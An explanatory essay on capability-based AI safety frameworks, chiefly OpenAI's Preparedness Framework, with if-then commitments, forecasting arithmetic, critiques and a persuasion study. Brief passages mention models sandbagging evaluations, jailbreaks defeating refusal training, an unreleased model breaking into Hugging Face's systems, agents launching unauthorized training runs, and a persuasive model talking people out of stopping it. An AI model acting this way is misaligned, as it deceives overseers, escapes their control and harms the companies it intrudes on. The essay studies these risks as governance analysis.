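# Track, evaluate, forecast, protect: the four-step logic of capability-based AI safety governance

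## Where the four steps come from

Under capability-based safety governance, an AI developer sets its precautions according to what a model can do. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon needs many more precautions than one that can only correct spelling, and the developer must have them working before releasing the model to the public. Three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written policies of this kind. OpenAI has summarized the approach in four steps: track, evaluate, forecast and protect.

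In October 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to work on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In its announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023), OpenAI used the term for future models that would exceed the best systems then available. It asked how a developer could build a framework for "monitoring, evaluation, prediction, and protection" against their dangerous capabilities. These correspond to the four steps of track, evaluate, forecast and protect.

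The wording took some weeks to settle. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that the team would identify, track and prepare for the risks of misuse. Aleksander Madry, the computer scientist who led the team, sent the US Senate a written statement while OpenAI was still drafting the framework. He described the team's work as evaluating, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risk and helping with mitigations, but he wrote that the coming document would describe how OpenAI would "identify, track and protect", a list that again left out forecasting.

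The four steps come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. In its opening lines, OpenAI conceded that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk was far behind where it ought to be. To help close the gap, OpenAI offered the framework as a "living document" describing its processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models".

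Tracking means keeping a running record of how dangerous models have become in a few chosen areas. Evaluating means testing a particular model to establish how dangerous it is in those areas. Forecasting means estimating when later models will become more dangerous, and protecting means having measures against that danger in place by then. The steps overlap somewhat, since OpenAI planned to track danger through evaluations. In a talk called *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry stressed that measurement was not enough and that the company also had to work out the procedures, infrastructure and partnerships that would protect people. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the framework in August 2026, saying it had wanted a guide for spotting progress in capability and for planning what the company would do as new capabilities emerged.

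### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm and at which the developer takes on set duties. It is described in words, not test scores. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it covers, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical capability opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

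In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The Beta version had a looser definition under the name "catastrophic risk". It gave the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands, and it expressly included existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Many of the harms that people associate with chatbots fall below this threshold, and OpenAI deals with those elsewhere in its safety work.

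A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, limit access to trusted customers, monitor how people use it, or guard its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. The Beta called these measures "mitigations".

Outsiders learn about all this mainly from system cards, in which developers report the tests and safeguards of released models. OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the framework's second version.

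### Who acts and who decides

The Beta gave the daily work to the Preparedness team, which was to run the evaluations, keep a "Scorecard" of risk levels, watch for misuse, look for dangers not yet listed, and forecast changes in risk. The team was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the decision. The board of directors oversees the leadership and can demand reports and reverse decisions.

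The leadership therefore holds most of the authority, and it also appoints the advisory group and its chair. Both versions state that the leadership may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Version 2 keeps this structure but assigns oversight to a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, and drops the Beta's line about consulting the board on appointments to the advisory group.

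Version 2 also gives the Preparedness team no role by name. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that a spokesperson denied this and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate subjects have separate leaders. Whether the team still exists matters less for testing, which specialists can do subject by subject, than for the monthly overview that the Beta had required from one team.

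OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) keeps the advisory group and the board committee. It says the company "may" take its determinations to the Safety Advisory Group, with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as overseer. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company.

### From the Beta to version 2

The December 2023 Beta stayed in use for sixteen months. In February 2025, before the Paris AI Action Summit, OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments and still presented the Beta as its guide to safe deployment (OpenAI, 2025). Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025.

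| | Beta, 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline steps | Track, evaluate, forecast, protect | Decide where to focus, measure capabilities, safeguard against severe harm, build trust |
| Areas covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
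| What the levels describe | Risk, before and after mitigations | Capability, with a separate judgement on safeguards |
| Main internal record | Scorecard | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |

OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because it had not used those levels in running the framework. It chose the new areas, now called Tracked Categories, using five published criteria. The change from risk to capability is more fundamental. Under the Beta, a model could score "high" before mitigations and "medium" after them, and OpenAI planned to use the same tests for both scores. Version 2 assesses what a model can do separately from how well OpenAI contains it.

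Three of the original verbs have clear counterparts among the new steps. Tracking became deciding where to focus, evaluating became measuring, and protecting became safeguarding. The fourth new step is building trust, which covers internal accountability, publication and outside experts. Forecasting has no heading of its own.

The Beta included forecasting in the first of its "five key elements", tracking by evaluation. In a separate passage on forecasting, OpenAI promised sustained research on how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger. The Preparedness team was responsible for forecasting, and restrictions could begin once the company forecast that a model would reach a given level. In one of the Beta's two hypothetical scenarios, the team discovers a better way of prompting a model, recalculates, and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months, when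 a new model finishes training. OpenAI therefore stops work on the new model until it has sufficient mitigations.

In version 2, the word "forecast" appears only in subordinate clauses. OpenAI will apply the framework to a model still in training if its "forecasts and threat models" justify doing so. Version 2 calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and the Safety Advisory Group may recommend investments that forecasts show are necessary for upcoming models. The framework does not say who should make these forecasts, and there is no monthly report to include them in.

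Under Version 2, OpenAI still looks ahead to some extent. It commits to start work on safeguards as soon as a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, but that depends on someone judging what is likely. The Beta had promised forecasting research without describing a method. OpenAI did not explain the change on forecasting. Its log of key changes has twelve entries, including one on giving lower priority to safety drills, but none on forecasting.

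### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other organisations had published such policies before OpenAI, which credited their "Responsible Scaling Policies" in the Beta. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and a thorough rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. The policies have much in common, though their terms differ. Anthropic's policy introduced "AI Safety Levels", while Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists shared features including conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, and a procedure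 for revising the policy. METR adds that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

### The version in force in December 2026

Version 2, published in April 2025, was still the latest version OpenAI had released as of December 2026. The company has said it is writing a new one.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both as background to its new precautions. On 1 September, in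 *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and linked to the framework page from April 2025, so a model had reached the Critical level before the framework was updated.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both date most of the framework to 2023. That understates how much the April 2025 revision changed the document as a whole, but it fits the Critical threshold for cybersecurity well, because OpenAI carried that definition over from the Beta almost word for word. The main difference is that a model once had to find and exploit flaws across "all software projects", and now has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is a less extreme requirement.

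Several other documents from 2026 are easy to mistake for the missing revision. In May OpenAI published a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

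On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was working on a framework to codify them. In late November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide capability thresholds. As reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, their text is a proposal to other developers and does not amend OpenAI's own rules.

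## Why the four steps are joined in one cycle

In the Beta, OpenAI gave a practical reason for forecasting. Many of the measures it would need at the "high" and "critical" levels, such as hardened security, "require adequate lead time to implement", so a developer that starts work on them only after a test shows danger will finish too late. OpenAI therefore planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" to help it prepare early for emerging risks.

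The full argument for joining the four steps has five premises:

1. Severe harm from an AI model depends on capabilities that the model either has or lacks.
2. Developers can measure those capabilities.
3. The safeguards that a dangerous model needs take a long time to build.
4. A model's capability can cross a threshold in less time than that.
5. The developer will act on a warning.

If severe harm depends on capabilities that developers can measure, developers have reason to test for those capabilities. If safeguards are slow to build and models improve quickly, a test result alone comes too late, so developers also need forecasts. Tests and forecasts protect people only if developers act on them, so developers need a duty to act as well.

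Leaving out any one step breaks the cycle. A developer that does not track has no list of abilities to test and no record of how they have grown. Without evaluation, it has no current level to forecast from. If it tests but does not forecast, it finds out that a model is dangerous only after building it, and must then either stop work while it builds safeguards or carry on without them. If it does everything except protect, it has accurate warning of a danger but no defence against it. The steps also have to be repeated, because each new model can change the forecast. In the Beta's hypothetical cybersecurity case, a better way of prompting a model was enough to change it.

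### What developers can measure and what takes time

Developers can measure dangerous capabilities more reliably in weak models than in strong ones, for reasons Holden Karnofsky gives in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Most tests set tasks, such as answering questions about biological weapons, that are far easier than causing a catastrophe. A model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making such a weapon. Once models improve enough to pass, these tests no longer show whether they could.

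For that stage, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one such test, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still add little to real-world danger. But no practical test could then show how much it would add, so he thought developers should assume a strong possibility that the model had the dangerous capability.

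The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores because models find shortcuts to the right answers. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, some models have done worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

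Some safeguards are slow to build because nobody yet knows how to make them work well. Karnofsky's examples were making models refuse harmful requests reliably, guarding their weights against determined thieves, and having a sound plan against models that seek power for themselves. When he wrote in December 2024, developers were already training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could get around the training with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. A little over a year later, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found that jailbreaking had become harder, though rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps still sometimes worked. Bengio called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to implement safeguards "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*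 (2026).

Other safeguards are slow to put in place because they take many people. Strong security for model weights requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) quotes Anthropic's report that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time.

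The argument for forecasting does not apply to safeguards that take little time and few resources to adopt. Karnofsky advises adopting these as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

The premise that developers will act on a warning is the hardest to check in advance, and competition gives them reasons not to act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the framework's Beta version promising if OpenAI honoured the spirit of its requirements and alarms rather than treating them as boxes to tick.

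### How much time a warning leaves

A simple formula shows when a warning comes early enough. Suppose that a single number, x, describes a model's present capability, that the threshold lies at T, and that capability doubles every d months. After t months, capability will have grown to x × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the time left:

time left = d × log₂(T/x)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. The warning is early enough only if

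d × log₂(T/x) > time to test + time to decide + time to build

In an illustrative case, a model is a factor of 8 (three doublings) below the threshold, and its developer needs 12 months to test, decide and build.

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Margin after 12 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 9 months to spare |
| 4 months | 12 months | None |
| 89 days | Just under 9 months | About 3 months too short |

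Doubling times of this order are realistic for some abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that would take a person under 10 minutes to completing ones that would take about half an hour. That is at least a threefold increase, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven and a half months or less.

Mistakes in testing use up this time. If a developer finds that a model is twice as capable as it had thought, one doubling has already happened. With a seven-month doubling time, the nine spare months shrink to two. With a four-month doubling time, the developer is four months late. The margin also shrinks if progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes seven months and the next two take four months each, the threshold is 15 months away and the margin is three months. The developer therefore has to keep testing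 after it has made a forecast.

The same formula gives how far below the threshold preparation must begin. To have 12 months to prepare, a developer must start when the threshold is about 3.3 times the present level if capability doubles every seven months, 8 times if it doubles every four, and about 17 times if it doubles every 89 days. Governments must start even earlier because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

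The formula is a simplification. Developers describe their thresholds in words, so x and T may have no agreed values, and Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, with no smooth doubling beforehand. The formula still shows that a developer with too little time can start preparing earlier, shorten the preparation or slow the model's development.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The warning had come with little or no time left to prepare, so OpenAI had to pause to get the time it needed.

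### If-then commitments

A developer can commit to act before anyone knows whether or when a danger will arise. In an if-then commitment, it promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development as long as necessary to ensure this. Karnofsky's main account of the idea is the Carnegie Endowment paper, written while he was a visiting scholar there. He also has a stake in the idea, since according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* he now works at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

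Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment paper concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. He calls such a capability a "tripwire".

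The "then" allows the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. It also requires the developer to store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects that, in practice, such a developer would have to pause development once there were signs that the capability was near.

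People who disagree about the future of AI can agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote will expect the developer to do little more than run tests. The rule also makes forecasts useful for planning. A company that expects the capability by a certain date can work backwards from it to decide when to assign people to security and jailbreak resistance, and how many.

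Because these commitments are costly and complicated, Karnofsky would reserve them for a few dangers. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, he looked for threats with at least a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The damage must remain that high even after society reacts. If a model made large-scale fraud easier, for example, early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became too great.

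If-then commitments are one response to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. If-then commitments ease this dilemma because people can decide on the response now and take on most of its burden only if the condition is met.

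Somebody must still judge whether the condition is met, usually on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution. Adding safeguards when a capability cannot be ruled out, rather than waiting until it is shown to be present, brings them in sooner but causes some false alarms. It is less clear whether such safeguards reduce harm in practice, since Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works.

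Karnofsky thinks the method works best for risks where prevention is possible and important. Harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and he thinks noticing and reacting may work better for them. No one can be sure that today's list of dangers is the right one. He thinks some preparation would still be useful, because strong security for model weights protects against many threats, possibly including some that nobody has thought of.

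### The objection that capability is not risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University dispute the idea that safety depends on what a model can do. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main concern is misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links or attachments.

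A phishing email may look like any other email, perhaps with an urgent deadline and a request to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. So a developer could only stop its model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading information had far more impact on social media than false information, 50 times more in the case of vaccine hesitancy. Someone could ask a perfectly truthful model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

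They conclude that most defences against misuse must lie outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want researchers to judge marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

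Other critics emphasize propensity, or what a model tends to do, which a capability score can miss. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

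These objections show that capability is not sufficient for harm. Defenders of capability thresholds reply that it is still necessary. For a given route to severe harm, one can write the probability as a product:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(attempt) × P(access) × P(defences fail)

Each factor after the first is a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The probability of an attempt includes the model's propensity, because the attempt may come from the model itself or from a malicious user. If the model lacks the capability, the product is zero. If good tests put the chance that it has the capability at 1 percent, the risk by that route cannot exceed 1 percent. A positive result limits the risk estimate much less, because the danger then depends on all the other factors.

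Measuring capability also has a practical advantage. A developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it and before anyone comes to harm, but cannot observe in advance who will try to misuse the model or how well society's defences will hold.

The reply is strongest for rare capabilities. Very few people can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so a model that could do so would change the situation even if every other factor stayed the same. For common capabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look elsewhere is sound. Many models can already write a persuasive email, so finding that another one can gives a developer almost no information about what precautions to take.

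Whether models will matter that much for biological weapons is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet. They think the hard parts are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. Karnofsky is concerned with those hard parts too. He imagines a model acting as an expert who answers questions throughout the work and looks at photographs and videos of it. When he wrote, researchers were still testing whether even a human expert could guide a novice remotely in this way. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how much material barriers hold people back.

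Karnofsky accepts much of the argument about context, writing in the Carnegie Endowment paper that "No AI risk is only about AI". Strict enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make these weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. A threshold therefore depends on society's defences, and the same model could be dangerous one year and tolerable another. In a more general reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it, so ruling out either place in advance is unhelpful.

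Narayanan and Kapoor support red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, as an early warning of what adversaries can do with the latest models, so that others can prepare. They would put outside groups in charge, because a developer that discovers a serious form of misuse it cannot prevent must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway. Their preference for defences outside the AI company also makes early warning more important, because protection that many organisations have to build may well take longer than a safeguard the company controls. Email scanners, for example, have existed for a couple of decades and became good only gradually.

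Propensity, or what a model tends to do, creates a harder problem for the cycle. One can measure an ordinary tool's ability before considering how it will be used, but if a model tends to underperform in tests, its developer may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability. Propensity also matters more as models become stronger, because a highly capable model could do serious damage without a malicious user. In the Beta, OpenAI partly accounted for this by requiring, at the "critical" level, dependable evidence that a model would not begin tasks of that level of risk unless someone explicitly told it to.

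### Acting without waiting for a signal

Some critics agree that dangerous capabilities are the right concern but see no reason to wait for a threshold. They want developers to build strong safeguards at once, or to stop.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses Karnofsky's idea to argue that AI companies should pause development. It lists conditions for a pause that people might plausibly have set in 2020, such as a model showing what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition on the list, and that nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. One reply, based on Karnofsky's criteria, is that a sign of deception is a reason for concern but justifies a pause only if someone can connect it to a plausible route to very great damage. The essay still identifies a real weakness, which is that the commitments don't restrain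 anyone if people rewrite the conditions whenever a model meets them.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers whether visible events, such as a pandemic caused with the help of AI or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, might persuade society to act. To be useful, such an event would have to be likely and come early enough for people to react. The paper finds it quite plausible that no event will draw an adequate response, and concludes that policymakers should act now. Capability tests have a great advantage over such events because they are meant to give a warning before any disaster happens. But they may persuade fewer people, since a test result is easier to dispute than an attack.

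*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes basic precautions that fall between waiting and stopping. It calls on developers to install tools that detect AI agents misusing the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorized training runs, and to tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Even this minimum list uses an if-then rule for one of its most demanding measures, security against theft, which applies if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

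The case against building everything at once is mainly that safeguards can also do damage. Karnofsky judges a safeguard by whether it prevents more expected damage than it causes, including the loss from delaying or restricting useful applications. Strong safeguards on a model that is far from any threshold may fail that test. But he argues that AI companies should commit to safeguards without waiting for a thorough cost-benefit analysis, since they do not wait for one before building larger systems. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he recommended releasing risk policies early and improving them through use. He also conceded in the Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments will probably never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are both huge and imminent.

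The practical importance of this disagreement depends on how much time is left. A developer with nine months to spare can use them to learn which safeguards a model needs. If it has no time to spare, its own conditional rule requires it to hold the model back and build the safeguards now, as the critics want. It is hard for a developer to know which situation it is in, because misjudging the model's capability by a factor of two can leave it short of time when it thought it had months to spare.

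## Tracking: choosing which capabilities to watch

Tracking requires a developer to choose a short list of dangerous capabilities and monitor them as its models improve and people find new uses for them. It is broader than testing a single model, which shows what that model can do at one moment. Tracking determines which capabilities the developer tests for, and it draws on evidence that tests don't supply, such as misuse after release. A capability left off the list has no threshold, so a model can acquire it without any duty taking effect.

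### The Beta's list and scorecard

In the Beta, OpenAI listed four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive, copy itself and do AI research without human help. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Some categories were broad. Persuasion, for example, included deception and social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over secrets or access.

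Keeping the categories separate let OpenAI give each one its own specialists, tests and safeguards, and so avoid restricting a whole model because of one danger. Abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, so OpenAI's duties would begin as soon as any one category reached a higher level of risk.

The Preparedness team was to record these levels in a scorecard, with one score before mitigation and one after it for each category. For the first score, the team would test versions of the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the misuse in question. OpenAI would use that score to decide how closely to guard the model and which safeguards to build. It could release the model only if the second score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower.

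OpenAI included an invented scorecard to show how this would work. Persuasion was "medium" before mitigation, meaning the model could persuade people about as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. Safeguards reduced the model's persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. Most of the supporting evidence came from tests, such as whether the model's text changed political beliefs or increased donations to charity. The entry also included evidence of how many users were attempting political persuasion and whether any election campaigns relied on OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned to monitor real misuse in this way partly to improve its tests.

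The scorecard had a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The row was useful mainly because it made the Preparedness team responsible for looking for new dangers. The team was to follow new research and observed misuse, and to argue for a new category if it found a danger that needed one. The invented scorecard rated unknown unknowns "low", though it is hard to see what evidence could support that rating.

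### Five criteria for the list

In version 2, OpenAI introduced explicit rules for choosing what to track. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
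- **Severe:** a plausible scenario would cause harm large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

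These rules changed the list considerably.

| Area in the Beta | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical and biological threats | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category |
| Model autonomy: AI self-improvement | Tracked Category |
| Model autonomy: long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation | Two Research Categories |
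| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Unknown unknowns | No separate process |

OpenAI also added two Research Categories: sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

Biological weapons show how a danger gets onto the list. A model could lead to harm by acting as an expert adviser to novices, including for laboratory work. OpenAI can test for this with evaluations it has built for five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. An attack with a highly lethal agent that spreads easily could kill millions of people, and society would have few defences against it. The danger is net new if the model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021, a comparison OpenAI includes in its High threshold.

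Nuclear weapons are at least as severe a danger, but OpenAI moved them to a Research Category. Basic design information is public, but much of the expertise needed to build a weapon is secret, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The case for tracking is therefore weak mainly because OpenAI can't adequately measure the risk, although the physical barriers also make it less plausible that a model's help would lead to a weapon. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they do.

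Persuasion lost its place altogether. OpenAI wrote that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without specifying which criteria they failed.

The net new criterion depends heavily on the year chosen for comparison. OpenAI set the High threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that with a 2021 baseline, models would already have been very close to this threshold when OpenAI published it in April 2025. A later baseline raises the threshold because it treats the AI help researchers already had as normal.

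Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's continually updated scorecard with Capabilities Reports, each covering a model due for release. Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the "low" and "medium" levels, which had helped him compare models that were still well short of danger. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), he had given the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo about 1.5 for persuasion and 2.2 for unknown unknowns, his highest score in any category. With only two levels, the risk in a category can rise substantially without changing its official rating.

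Listing a capability does not guarantee that a developer will monitor it well. Cybersecurity was on both of OpenAI's lists, yet the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion mainly because it judged that many of persuasion's risks need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work on content provenance, the technical standards and laws that help people find out where content came from. It also relied on its own usage rules. When it announced version 2, it mentioned restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating covert influence operations.

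Mowshowitz accepted that society must deal with many of the milder risks, but he thought this didn't address the levels of persuasion that the Beta had called "high" and "critical". A model at the Beta's critical level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. He inferred that OpenAI had excluded persuasion because its harms are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and argued that this reasoning misses how persuasion works. A sufficiently persuasive model could persuade people not to stop it. It could also convince them that it wasn't especially persuasive, so they might not even recognize the danger.

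Version 2 still covers part of this concern in two Research Categories. The one on undermining safeguards includes models that deceive their overseers, and the one on long-range autonomy includes social engineering. OpenAI removed the broader question of how well a model can change ordinary people's minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured that ability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

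In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a person, without telling them which, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best.

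| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to about the same message length and writing speed as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely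 predicted how persuasive it was, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

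When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

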